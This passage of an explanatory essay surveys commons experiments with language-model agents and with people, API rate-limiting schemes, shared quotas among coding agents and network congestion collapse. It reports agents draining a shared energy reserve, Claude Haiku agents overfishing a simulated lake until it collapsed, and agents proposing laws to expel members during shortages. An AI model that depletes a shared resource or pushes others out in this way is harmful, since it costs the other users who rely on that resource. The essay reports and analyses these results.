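The agents may also have misunderstood how the reserve refills. The instructions describe the supply as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That description would fit a well at any level, but it fits the actual reserve only above half capacity. The agents could see the inflow expected in the current round, but had no record of earlier rounds to compare it with. Although the instructions warned that heavy use lowers the reserve's capacity, an agent that took the description at face value had reason to expect a nearly empty reserve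 to recover quickly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between limited planning, partial understanding of the renewal and failure to coordinate.

Reasoning for longer helped one model out of three. At the slowest regrowth setting, it cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, changes small enough to be chance. Gemini's improvement suggests that some of the depletion came from not thinking the problem through, as Piatti and colleagues also concluded about GovSim.

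In their list of limitations, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the logistic rule an abstraction, which is the main obstacle to applying their results to real energy storage. They chose it because it provides a clear level against which to measure depletion. A study of physical storage would need outside generation, limits on charging, and wear specific to the battery's chemistry. Solar panels charge an empty battery as readily as a half-full one, so a battery that runs flat on Monday night can be useful again on Tuesday (a later section recalculates the reserve with a constant inflow). The habit of requesting whatever is missing could well appear in a real energy community, but the permanent collapse comes from the logistic rule.

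### A lake that shrinks

An experimenter can also make a resource scarcer by reducing how much it can hold. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, did this in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of GovSim's lake in which the agents can make binding laws. Five agents fish for up to twelve rounds under the doubling rule. Unlike GovSim's fishers, each agent needs seven tons a round to eat. It must cover any shortfall from savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good.

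The lake always starts at 100 tons. In one version its capacity stays there, and in the other two it falls by up to 15 tons a round until it reaches 65 or 56. Rehm ran eight models five times each, with and without the power to make laws. A group survives intact if it completes all twelve rounds and nobody starves. (Expelling a member doesn't count against it.)

| Final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
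|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Results for individual models suggest that the drop from 52.5% to zero came from agents keeping their catch constant as the lake shrank, rather than from a loss of restraint under pressure. Playing without laws at a capacity of 100, GPT-5.4 Mini's agents kept everyone alive in every run and caught exactly the seven tons each that they needed. When the capacity fell to 65, the lake was empty after eight rounds in every run, and when it fell to 56, after seven. These figures fit agents that went on catching seven tons each. From 56 tons, a total catch of 35 leaves 21, which double to 42. The next catch leaves 7, which double to 14, too little for everyone in the following round.

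At a capacity of 56, fishing could not have fed all five agents indefinitely. A catch of 28 tons a round could have sustained four of them, but the fifth needed food from somewhere else. At 65 the shortage was milder, and the agents failed more from a lack of foresight than from greed. In principle, all five could have lasted by catching extra in the plentiful early rounds and saving it, which would have just covered the later shortfall.

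Claude Haiku 4.5 did fail through lack of restraint. When the lake's capacity stayed at 100 tons and there were no laws, its agents took more than half the capacity in every round, and the fish lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 failed by fishing too little. At a capacity of 100, its agents never overfished and the lake survived every run, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were alive at the end. The rest starved, though the lake could have fed all five. Both models score zero for intact survival at this capacity.

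The laws are short computer programs that can cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the game and reports its effects before the agents vote. With a capacity of 100, Haiku's agents survived intact in four of five runs with laws, up from none without them, presumably because a binding limit restricted their catches when voluntary restraint had not. Across all eight models, survival rose from 52.5% to 75%, which is suggestive but not statistically significant after Rehm's correction for multiple tests. In the shrinking lakes, a catch limit low enough to protect the fish was too low to feed five agents, and laws made almost no difference.

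Two changes did help at 56. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 tons at the start, eleven of forty runs ended intact, ten of them with all five agents still in the game. Once the lake has shrunk, it falls short of the group's needs by seven tons a round, or about 60 tons over the game, so the treasury was large enough if the agents agreed to share it. Extended reasoning also led to eleven intact runs, but in all of them the group had reduced its needs by expelling members.

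Without extended reasoning, agents made 16.9% of their proposals for laws that would immediately remove a named agent, but only 1.6% of these passed. Rehm took an expulsion law from one game and put different versions of it to a vote. Agents approved it 8.3% of the time when the ballot named someone who would leave at once, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. So under a real shortage, survival depended on whether the group could agree to share savings or lose a member. A low survival rate there is poor evidence about how agents would treat a resource that can meet everyone's needs.

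### How people respond to faster regrowth

Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2013), in *Linking Appropriation of Common Resources and Provision of Public Goods*, note that commons experiments with people, like those with language models, frequently end in collapse. Economists have also varied regrowth in experiments with people, and two of these studies bear on the speed of regrowth.

If regrowth is fast enough, self-interest and conservation may not conflict. Suppose five users expect to take all of next round's stock and divide it equally. Under the doubling rule, a ton that one user leaves becomes two tons, but that user can expect to get only a fifth of them, or 0.4 tons, and so loses by leaving it. If each ton left grew into six, the user's fifth would be 1.2 tons, and the user would gain by leaving it even if the others were greedy.

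Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, reach a similar conclusion from a formal model. Self-interested users in the model preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows above a certain rate, and deplete it if it regrows more slowly. When they tested the model in the laboratory, they found that fast regrowth was necessary for good management but not sufficient. The makeup of the group also mattered. Before the game, the researchers measured how willing each person was to follow a rule at some cost to themselves. In the 2013 version of the paper, they report that groups managed the resource better when people were matched with others of similar willingness.

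Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh (2004), in *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment*, studied whether people hold back for the sake of later users. They analysed the choices of 144 students recruited at the University of Bonn. The students played in groups of three, and four groups formed a chain, with each group after the first inheriting the stock the previous one had left. Each student chose an effort level from 1 to 8 once, without knowing the group's place in the chain. More effort brought a student a larger share of the group's earnings but reduced the total once the group's combined effort exceeded 9. A group earned the most if each member chose 3, and twice as much as if each chose 6, the level a self-interested player would choose.

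The experiment had a fast and a slow version, with the same payoffs in relation to the stock and different rules for passing it on. If x is the group's total effort, the next group's stock is the current one multiplied by

1 − (x − 21)/24 in the fast version, and

1 − (x − 6)/24 in the slow version.

Three selfish students, with a total effort of 18, would increase the fast stock by an eighth and halve the slow one. Even 3 each, the best choice for the group itself, would shrink the slow stock by an eighth. They would have needed to choose 2 each to hold it steady.

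The students held back less in the slow version, where average effort was 5.42, compared with 4.38 in the fast one. Fischer and colleagues had expected the opposite, since later groups in the slow version had the greatest need for earlier groups to hold back. Every chain began with a stock worth 9.15 German marks. By the fourth group, the four fast chains had between 19.73 and 22.92 marks, and the four slow chains had between 1.11 and 1.92.

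Most of that divergence comes from the rule for passing on the stock. If the students in the slow version had chosen 4.38 on average, like those in the fast one, their stock would still have shrunk by about two thirds by the fourth group. If the students in the fast version had chosen 5.42, their stock would still have grown by about 70%. The students' behaviour did differ, but much less than the outcomes did, so an observer who saw only the final stocks could easily conclude that one set of students was careful and the other reckless.

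The students in the slow version also expected their partners to show more restraint than they showed themselves. Almost two thirds chose a higher effort than they predicted for the others, and their predictions were too optimistic. Fischer and colleagues infer that knowing how hard it was to sustain the stock encouraged people to leave the sacrifice to others. They also mention the simpler possibility that the table of consequences alone affected how students saw the task, since the decision sheet showed only positive numbers in the fast version and mainly negative ones in the slow version.

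These experiments and the one with the energy reserve give no general rule for how behaviour changes with the speed of regrowth. The Bonn students held back more when regrowth was fast, while the language-model households depleted their reserve further in the fast-regrowth check, though their needs had also grown. Across the experiments, slower regrowth does seem to make the stock decline faster at a given rate of use, so a collapse rate measured at one speed of regrowth can't be applied to another, even when both resources breed.

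### A visible threshold

Regrowth can also drop abruptly when a grassland or coral reef has lost too much of its stock, and growth may recover only after the stock has risen well above the level at which the drop began.

An experiment at Stockholm University reproduced this with 150 participants in 41 groups, most of them groups of four. Each group shared a stock of up to 50 units, and regrowth peaked at 9 units. For half the groups, regrowth changed gradually with the stock. For the others, regrowth was the same at 20 units and above, but it fell from 7 units to 1 as soon as the stock dropped below 20, and the higher rate returned only once the stock had climbed back to 25. Participants knew their own group's growth rule and could talk at any time.

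The threshold made the resource more fragile, but groups that faced it overused the stock less often and earned more. Theory partly predicts this, since letting the stock fall below 20 reduced their earnings more. But it predicts no difference between groups that cooperate fully, because they should keep the stock where the two versions are the same. Yet groups that cooperated throughout reached 85% to 87% of the best possible earnings with the threshold, compared with 66% to 69% without it.

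The experimenters think the danger prompted groups to talk more effectively, which made it easier to agree and to share what they knew about the resource. This is plausible, but they measured communication by participants' own ratings, which they had for only about three quarters of the groups. If language-model agents respond the same way, their collapse rate in a game with smooth regrowth could overstate the danger for a resource with a known threshold. The energy-reserve and shrinking-lake experiments don't test this, because neither varied how abruptly regrowth fails.

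Even with smooth regrowth, the outcome can depend on the initial stock. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of people drew on a renewable resource in continuous time, so they could adjust their use at any moment instead of once a round. Play settled into several different steady states. Aggressive strategies depended on the size of the initial stock, and the experimenters suggest that a healthy initial stock would lead to better use. Simple rules of thumb did about as well as the best equilibrium in their model. A rule of thumb can evidently work if it responds to the stock, but households that request whatever they lack will drain a reserve that refills too slowly to meet their requests.

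### A stock that starts afresh

None of these experiments compares a stock that regrows with one that is fully refilled at fixed intervals. Fischer and colleagues come closest with the third version of their experiment, "restart", in which every group in a chain received the same stock of 9.15 marks, whatever earlier groups had done. Restraint could therefore help the other two members of the same group, but not later groups.

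Average effort in this version was 5.27. Students took slightly less than in the slow version, where their choices did affect later groups, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. Restarting with a full stock therefore did not, by itself, make students greedier than slow regrowth did. They were less careful than students in the fast version, where average effort was 4.38, and that difference is statistically significant.

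Students behaved very similarly in the slow and restart versions, with average effort only 0.15 apart, which allows a rare comparison of the two refill rules. The slow stock lost at least 79% of its value over three transfers in every chain, while the restart stock lost nothing. Students in the restart version still earned much less than they could have, because members of the same group reduced each other's earnings. The reset protected later groups from that loss but did not reduce it for the group that caused it.

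The restart version differs from an API quota. Each student made only one decision, so no one experienced a shortage and then saw the stock return. No one could learn to save the most urgent work for just after a reset, or to rush in before others did. The three members of a group also shared the earnings and chose at the same time, so none of them could arrive to find that the others had already used up the day's allowance.

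## How do quotas that reset on a clock run out?

In the daily credit pool that Reid and colleagues describe, an agent that starts work at noon may be too late because the others have already spent all the credits. Its wait then depends on the rate limiter, the program that counts requests and rejects those over the limit. Common designs can enforce the same limit, say 100 requests a minute, very differently.

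### Counting to a hundred

The simplest design is the fixed window. GitHub (2021) describes how the limiter behind its own API works. For each client (a program that sends requests), the limiter stores a count and the time at which that count expires. Every request adds one to the count. If the count is over the limit and has not expired, the limiter rejects the request. Once the count expires, the limiter ignores it and starts again from zero, regardless of how much the client had used.

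A client can therefore send twice the limit around a reset. If the limit is 100 requests a minute and windows start on the minute, a client can send 100 requests at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:01, which makes 200 in two seconds. antirez, in *Rate Limiting Patterns*, rates the fixed window as poor at handling bursts for this reason. GitHub's windows open with a client's first request instead of on the minute, but that hardly helps. A client can send one request at 12:00:00, 99 more at 12:00:59 and 100 as soon as the window has closed, which makes 199 within seconds.

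A sliding window counts the requests made in the sixty seconds before each new one. An exact limiter records when every request arrived, and each unit comes back one minute after someone used it. The client that sent 100 requests at 12:00:59 can send no more until 12:01:59. Storing every arrival time takes memory, so some services estimate the count instead. Unkey, which makes software for managing APIs, adds the current window's count to a shrinking share of the previous window's. Fifteen seconds into a minute, three quarters of the previous minute's count is still included. If a client made 80 requests in the previous minute and has made 30 in this one, the estimate is 30 + 0.75 × 80 = 90, so a limit of 100 leaves room for ten more. The estimate assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread. After the burst at 12:00:59, it would let through about 50 requests by 12:01:30,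 when an exact record would allow none.

The token bucket is the constant refill described earlier. (A token here is permission to make one request, not a unit of text processed by a language model.) For 100 requests a minute, the bucket holds up to 100 tokens and gains one every 0.6 seconds. When a request arrives, the limiter adds the tokens accrued since the last request, up to the cap of 100, then removes one, or rejects the request if there is less than one. A client that empties a full bucket at 12:00:59 has three tokens at 12:01:01 and a full bucket again at 12:01:59. It can still make nearly 200 requests in a minute, but it can make the second hundred only as new tokens accrue.

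Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues free security certificates to websites, chose an algorithm that is closely related to the token bucket and was originally designed for telephone networks, because it enforces limits continuously. The algorithm stores only one time per client. In the example, each request moves that time 0.6 seconds later, and the limiter rejects any request that would move it more than a minute ahead of the clock.

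The difference between a quota that resets on a clock and one that refills continuously matters most to users who make a request after the quota has run out. In *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA*, Brandur describes using up GitHub's allowance of 5,000 requests an hour and then having to wait 51 minutes. A token bucket with the same hourly limit would have allowed another request in less than a second.

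Real limiters also have flaws. GitHub's earlier limiter kept its counts in a cache that sometimes deleted them when it filled up, so clients got a fresh allowance before their window ended. The replacement raised the count only after a request finished, so a client could exceed the limit by sending another request while its last permitted one was still running. Many agents working in parallel would probably do this more often than a single script.

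### Which rule applies where

Most providers combine several rules. Anthropic uses a token bucket for its API's per-minute limits and resets its spending caps each calendar month. An organisation on the lowest standard tier can spend $500 a month. If it reaches the cap on the tenth, it cannot use the API until midnight UTC on the first of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit. The exhaustion is still temporary, but it lasts about three weeks.

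Google resets the daily request quota of its Gemini API at midnight Pacific time and also limits some customers' spending over a rolling ten-minute window. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm behind its API limits, and the sample values in its documentation don't make it clear. One sample, with 59 of 60 requests left and one second until full, fits a bucket that gains a request every second. Another, with 149,984 of 150,000 tokens left and six minutes until full, doesn't fit any per-minute limit.

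Subscriptions work more like the daily pool. On most paid Claude plans, the user's first message starts a five-hour window, and Anthropic restores the whole allowance when the window ends. A second, weekly limit resets at a fixed time assigned to the account. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has five-hour and weekly windows on ChatGPT plans, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. GitHub (2026) moved all plans for Copilot, its coding assistant, to billing by credits on 1 June, with a monthly allowance of credits included.

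| Allowance | How it refills | Who draws on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, per minute | Token bucket | Everyone in the organisation |
| Anthropic API, monthly spending | Reset on the first of the month | Everyone in the organisation |
| OpenAI API | Algorithm not named | Everyone in the organisation or project |
| Gemini API, requests per day | Reset at midnight Pacific time | Everyone in the project |
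| GitHub REST API | Fixed window of one hour | One user's tokens and apps |
| Claude subscription | Five-hour and weekly windows | One account, across Claude products |
| Codex on a ChatGPT plan | Five-hour and weekly windows | One account, across several agent features |
| Individual Copilot plan | Monthly credits | One account |

OpenAI's and Google's API limits, like Anthropic's, are commons shared by colleagues. An allowance that belongs to one account is not a commons among people, but it can become one among agents if one person runs several at once. On GitHub, for example, one program can use up another's allowance. Some apps on a business plan may make 15,000 requests an hour for a user, but these also count against the 5,000 available to that user's personal access tokens. After an app has made 10,000 requests, it can still make 5,000 more, but a script using a personal token can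 make none.

When one owner runs all the agents, the problem is one of scheduling, because the owner bears all the losses when the agents interfere with each other and can tell some of them to wait. Colleagues who share an organisation's limit also have conflicting interests, like the players in the fishing games. Unlike the five independent fishers in those games, though, they have an employer who can give them orders.

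Agents can also hit a per-minute limit within a second. Anthropic says it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* gives the same warning. (429 is the standard code for too many requests.) Ten agents that start together can therefore all get errors while most of the minute's allowance is unused.

Many subscribers who use up their allowance can now continue without waiting for the next scheduled reset. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains how users can buy credits and continue at API prices, which does not affect their usual resets. Both companies have also given some subscribers extra resets that they can save and use when they choose.

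### The race within a window

Users who share a quota that resets on a fixed schedule have little reason to hold back, because others may take whatever they leave and any credits still unused at the reset expire.

Suppose five agents share 100 credits a day, reset at midnight, and each has 30 credits' worth of work spread evenly over the 24 hours. If they do the work as it comes up, the pool runs out at four in the afternoon, and each agent has had 20 credits. If one agent spends its 30 credits just after midnight, the pool runs out at two in the afternoon, and the other four get 17.5 each. If all five spend as fast as they can after midnight, each gets 20 again, but the pool is empty within minutes, and a task that arrives in the morning has to wait until the next day.

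An agent could still benefit from saving a credit for something urgent later in the day if it could count on getting that credit. But if all five agents will want the credit later and have an equal chance of getting it, saving makes sense only when the later use is worth more than five times the present one. In a group of fifty, the later use would have to be worth more than fifty times as much. Agents trying to secure a share can therefore empty a pool early, even when all of them would prefer to have credits left in the afternoon.

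A token bucket shortens the race. Agents can rush to empty a full bucket, but they can't take the next hour's refill in advance, so latecomers can compete for new tokens as they arrive. Holding back while the bucket is full saves nothing, because any new tokens are lost.

When a window opens with the first message, even a user with no competitors can gain by sending that message early. A Claude subscriber who works from nine to two and sends the first message at nine has one allowance for the whole session. If the subscriber sends a trivial message at seven instead, the window resets at noon, and the same five hours of work can draw on two allowances. The weekly limit still caps total use, so the early message only lets the subscriber use more of that total in one session.

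In the halibut fisheries of the north-east Pacific, crews raced for a fixed quota until the season lasted only days. Regulators set a catch limit for the year and closed the season when the fleet reached it. No boat owned any part of the quota, so a crew could secure a larger share only by fishing faster. In British Columbia, the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990, even though Canada had already limited the number of licences. By the early 1990s, boats in the main Alaskan grounds landed most of the year's halibut in two or three openings of about 24 hours each. Crews went out in bad weather because they had no other day to fish. The catch reached processors all at once, so they froze much of it instead of selling it fresh at a better price.

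The quota limited how many fish the fleet took, but crews suffered and their catch lost value. British Columbia gave each boat its own share of the quota in 1991, and Alaska did the same in 1995. Crews no longer had to race each other for the fish, and the seasons lengthened to around eight months. Within a season, a boat under the shared quota had faced much the same choice as an agent with a shared daily pool. The parallel with an API is imperfect, though, because halibut breed and regulators base each year's limit on the state of the stock.

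Organisations can divide an API allowance in a similar way. Anthropic lets customers set lower limits for each workspace, a subdivision of their account. In its example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000. The other workspaces can always share the remaining 10,000, plus whatever the first one leaves unused. Unlike a halibut share, the limit doesn't reserve the full 30,000 for the first workspace.

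In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lifted the five-hour limit on Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer research tasks, and left only the weekly one. It restored the five-hour limit for Plus subscribers on 25 August, Android Authority reported. According to 9to5Mac and Android Authority, Thibault Sottiaux, who runs both products, said that the shorter limit spreads the load on OpenAI's computers, which helps keep the weekly allowance generous, and that casual users had been using up their week by accident. Each subscriber has a separate allowance, but they all share a commons they don't see, the computers that must handle their requests when everyone works at once.

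### Eleven agents on one key

In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe starting eleven Claude Code agents at once on 15 April 2026 to write scripts demonstrating security flaws. The agents shared one Anthropic API key and one network proxy, a program that passes requests on. Eight finished. Three failed partway through, after using about 45,000 tokens of text each, and their work was lost. Agyemang and colleagues put the waste at 135,000 tokens and about fifteen minutes. They say the API had enough capacity for all eleven, and that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the three failures.

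They didn't rerun the job with staggered starts, so this is a judgement, though a plausible one. The errors also suggest the quota didn't run out. Two agents lost their connection and the third received code 502, which means a server in the chain got a bad response from the next one. An agent over its limit would normally receive code 429. The incident is good evidence that agents can interfere with each other when they start together, but weaker evidence about quotas.

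Agyemang and colleagues then built HiveMind, a program that sits between the agents and the API and controls when each request goes through. They tested it on a mock API with simulated agents. Each agent made a series of calls and stopped permanently at the first error it couldn't recover from. These were the results at 50 requests a minute with no other faults.

| Agents | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
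|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 0% |

The result could jump from none to all, even though an overloaded API still serves 50 requests a minute, if the agents advance in step. Suppose each agent needs eight calls. Five agents need 40 in all, which is within the limit. Ten need 80, and after the first 50, each has made five calls and still needs three. The next call fails for every agent, and all ten give up. If six agents had gone first, the same allowance would have covered the 48 calls they needed to finish, and the other four could have followed a minute later.

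Real agents cope better with rate limits than these do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's official software kits retry some rejected requests automatically, so a single 429 doesn't have to end a session. Anthropic also now gives an organisation on its lowest standard tier 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Fable 5.2, 80 times the mock API's limit. The limit of 500,000 uncached input tokens a minute may be reached sooner, since ten agents can use it up with one request of 50,000 tokens each.

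HiveMind limits how many requests run at once, slows down as the allowance nears its end, halves the number of simultaneous requests after an error, and retries failed requests itself, so that the agent notices only a delay. It can also give each agent a budget and let urgent tasks go first. Agyemang and colleagues had expected the limit on simultaneous requests to be enough. To check, they switched off parts of the program in a simulation of the April incident, with eleven agents, 60 requests a minute and random faults in 13% of calls. With everything on, no agent failed. Without retries, seven failed. With only the limit on simultaneous requests, nine did. (In their main series of tests, the full program lost 18% of the agents in the same scenario, so a difference of one or two agents means little.)

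The design of the test is part of the explanation. Queueing does not prevent random faults, so an agent that gives up at the first fault gets through eight calls only 0.87⁸ of the time, or about one time in three. An agent that retries is only briefly delayed. A good queue might have done better in a test without random faults.

But retrying also works because of the refill rule. A request that the limiter rejects now will succeed once the window resets or the bucket gains a token, so the agents only have to change the timing of their requests. Waiting wouldn't help a fisher whose lake has collapsed. HiveMind sends all retries through one queue because agents that retry separately can all come back at once and hit the limit again.

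The failed agents lost their work. A coding agent builds up context over dozens of calls, each depending on the last, and Agyemang and colleagues put a typical session at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens. A per-minute allowance is full again a minute after the crash, but the session has to start from the beginning, and the wasted tokens still count towards the month's spending. Some designs protect the work. HiveMind saves an agent's state before stopping it for exceeding its budget, and on many plans OpenAI lets Codex continue its current task, within reason, after the user reaches a limit.

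### Capacity that lasts a moment

HiveMind succeeds because one program receives all the requests and can put them in order. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied agents with no coordinator, like cars approaching a charging station. At each step, seven agents decide whether to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them, depending on the experiment. There is no stock, because unused capacity disappears at the end of the step and an overload doesn't change the next step's capacity. Each step is in effect a very short fixed window.

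The agents run on small, old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model sees how many agents made requests in recent steps and predicts the next number. Code outside the model, which knows the capacity, adds up the probabilities of all the numbers that would fit. Call the result f. The agent then makes a request with probability

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is the agent's disposition. At p = 1 it follows the forecast, and at p = 0 it does the opposite. In some versions, agents adjust p according to how well they have done, and in the most elaborate one they also form groups with others of similar disposition.

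Johnson found that whether this sophistication helps depends on the ratio of capacity to agents. When the resource could serve more than about 60% of the agents, diverse models that adapted their behaviour almost never overloaded it. When it could serve less than about half, they did worse than the simplest baseline, in which each agent requests at random with a probability matched to capacity. If the resource can serve only one of seven agents, that baseline overloads it about 26% of the time, by the binomial formula, while the agents that formed groups overloaded it 91.5% of the time. Grouping reduced overload compared with adaptation alone when capacity was scarce, because it kept all seven agents from moving together, but increased it slightly when capacity was plentiful.

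The comparison favours the baseline, however. Its agents request at the right average rate because they have been given the capacity and the size of the group. The other agents are given neither and have to infer what they can from past demand. A fairer conclusion might be that random requests at the right rate are hard to beat when capacity is scarce, and that a deployer who knows the rate should build it in.

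Agents also score a point for staying away from an overloaded step. When there is room for only one agent, Johnson reports that some agents win 84.2% of the time, and describes this as individuals profiting while the system fails. But more than nine in ten steps are overloaded, so most of those wins must come from not using the resource. The experiment also provides little evidence of how a present-day agent would reason about a crowded API, because the models only supply a forecast, which outside code turns into a choice. Like Mori and Johnson's experiment, it does show that agents can overload a resource simply by trying to use it at the same moment.

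### What should everyone take?

An agent could choose the action it would want everyone to take, instead of guessing what the others will do. Economists call the result a Kantian equilibrium, after Immanuel Kant. In this equilibrium, no agent would prefer that everyone changed their action in the same way, whereas in the more familiar Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its action alone. The universalization sentence in GovSim uses a similar idea.

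Samoylenko, in *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, applied Kantian reasoning to shared computing. In a tragedy-of-the-commons game modelled on a local deployment, several agents share limited computing power. Some are told to maximise their own payoff and others to reason in the Kantian way, and Samoylenko tests whether adding the Kantian agents improves strategies and payoffs. The paper concludes that language models can reproduce this reasoning, with several qualifications, and that it may be useful in practice. The results depend on exactly how the instructions describe a Kantian agent, and in some cases weaker models seemed to do better than stronger ones. That makes it hard to recommend a particular prompt.

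The right answer to the Kantian question also depends on the refill rule. If five agents share 100 units, each should want everyone to take ten from GovSim's lake, but up to 20 from a pool that resets before anyone needs more. The GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake by taking 20 tons each, but the same equal shares would have used up a daily pool of 100 credits without reducing the next day's supply.

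*Kant-Q* (2026) turns the Kantian idea into a learning algorithm and tests it on GovSim's fishery, using simple trained programs instead of language models. The algorithm learns one action for all agents, given the stock per agent. Whether there were 5 agents or 200, each agent caught the full 120 tons over the year. The method requires the agents to experiment together during training, all trying the same catch at once. When they experimented independently, the algorithm hardly improved.

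Five agents that learned separately and were rewarded for the group's total catch also kept the lake from collapsing for all twelve months, averaging 113 tons each. But they overused it in 16% of agent-months and shared the catch unequally, because their reward did not depend on how the catch was divided. In a pool that resets on a clock, the provider has already fixed the total, so the agents can settle only who gets how much and when.

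## Can a resource that always resets still fail for good?

A resource that resets can still collapse. The provider that sets a quota can also shrink it, raise its price or withdraw it. Or the service behind the quota may fail and not come back. When the count returns to zero at midnight, the limiter will allow another 100 requests, but it can't ensure that a working server will answer them.

### A network full of copies

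Engineers met the first of these problems on the early internet. A network link has no stock to run down. If it can carry a thousand packets (small blocks of data) this second, it can carry another thousand the next, so an overload should end as soon as demand falls.

Nagle (1984), in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, explained why a congested network may not recover. A computer that sends a packet waits for an acknowledgement and resends the packet if none arrives in time. When traffic rises suddenly, packets queue at the switching points and take longer to arrive. Once the delay exceeds the longest time senders will wait, they send second and third copies of packets that are still in the queue, which makes the queue longer. The switching points run out of memory and drop packets, and the senders resend those too. Some copy of each packet eventually gets through, but the network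 carries every packet several times, and the amount of useful data it delivers falls to a small fraction of normal.

Nagle called this congestion collapse and described it as stable. Engineers at Ford Aerospace had deliberately pushed their own network into this state, and the network stayed collapsed. Adding memory at the switching points makes the collapse worse, because packets wait longer before they are dropped and senders make more copies in the meantime.

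In October 1986, congestion cut throughput between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, from 32,000 bits per second to 40, or about five characters a second. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced the problem to the software that decides when to send, and changed that software instead of enlarging the network. His guiding principle was that a connection in steady use should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left.

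A sender following Jacobson's rules starts with one packet and adds more as acknowledgements come back. It estimates both the average delay and how much delays vary, so that it doesn't mistake a slow packet for a lost one. If it has to send the same packet repeatedly, it waits exponentially longer between attempts. When a packet goes missing, it halves the amount of data it allows in transit, then raises that amount by only about one packet per round trip. HiveMind uses the same rule for simultaneous requests. The cut is much larger than the increase because a network saturates easily and recovers slowly.

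Jacobson recorded one connection with and without the gradual start. Without it, only 35% of the available bandwidth carried useful data, and the sender transmitted some data five times. The gradual start took about two seconds but avoided wasting any bandwidth on retransmission.

This remedy depends on restraint by every sender, as in the fishing games, but here the restraint is built into the software, so users don't have to choose it. It can still erode as it does in the games. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, warned that a vendor could sell a "faster TCP" (TCP is the protocol that Jacobson repaired) by making it back off less, and that competitors might follow until nobody backed off. A web browser could get the same advantage by opening several connections at once.

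Floyd also simulates a sender that ignores congestion. It shares a link with three well-behaved connections, but its packets must then cross a much slower line with only about 8.4% of the shared link's capacity. When it sends at 8.8% of the shared link's capacity, 95.5% of that capacity does useful work. When it sends at 131.5%, only 10.7% does. The aggressive sender still delivers only 8.4%, so it ruins the link for the others and gains nothing, whereas a fisher who takes too much does get more fish.

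### One server, two stable states

Data centres can fail in a similar way. In a metastable failure, an overload continues after the event that caused it has ended, because the system's own response keeps it overloaded. Bronson and colleagues (2021) brought many such incidents into one framework in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, based on years of running large systems. They call the initial event the "trigger" and the system's response the "sustaining effect". Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known the pattern.

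In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a small example of how retries do this. A server can handle ten requests a second and queue up to 150. Its clients normally make five requests a second. A client that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, up to five times. For ten minutes, the clients make 15 requests a second, then return to five.

During the surge, at least five more requests arrive each second than the server can handle, so the queue fills up within half a minute. A request that joins the end of a full queue waits 15 seconds, but its client times out after five. The server therefore spends all its time on requests that have already timed out. Each client retries five times, so the five new requests a second become 30 attempts a second, which keeps the queue full after the surge has ended.

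| | Working | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| New requests per second | 5 | 5 |
| Attempts per second, with retries | 5 | 30 |
| Attempts the server can handle per second | 10 | 10 |
| Wait in the queue | Close to zero | About 15 seconds |
| Requests answered in time | Nearly all | Almost none |

Both columns describe the same server with the same number of clients, and either state can persist. The figures are simple arithmetic from the settings and leave out the simulation's random variation. The server can recover from the second state without help only if attempts fall below ten a second. With six attempts per request, new requests would have to fall below about 1.7 a second, a third of the load the server handled easily before the surge. Once the queue has drained, the server can safely handle five new requests a second again.

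The server recovered by itself when its queue held 35 requests instead of 150. A full queue took three and a half seconds to clear, so the server answered every accepted request in time and rejected the rest immediately. The longer queue had made the system more fragile, as Nagle found with more memory.

Operators often accept this fragility because it saves money. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests from stored copies, the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

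Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in detail. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in their main table, and engineers reduced the load directly in over 55%, for instance by dropping requests. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Huang and colleagues relied on what companies chose to publish, and for some incidents the evidence of a sustaining effect was unclear. We can infer little from their figures about how often an ordinary overload turns into a lasting one, because overloads that pass quickly are seldom reported publicly.

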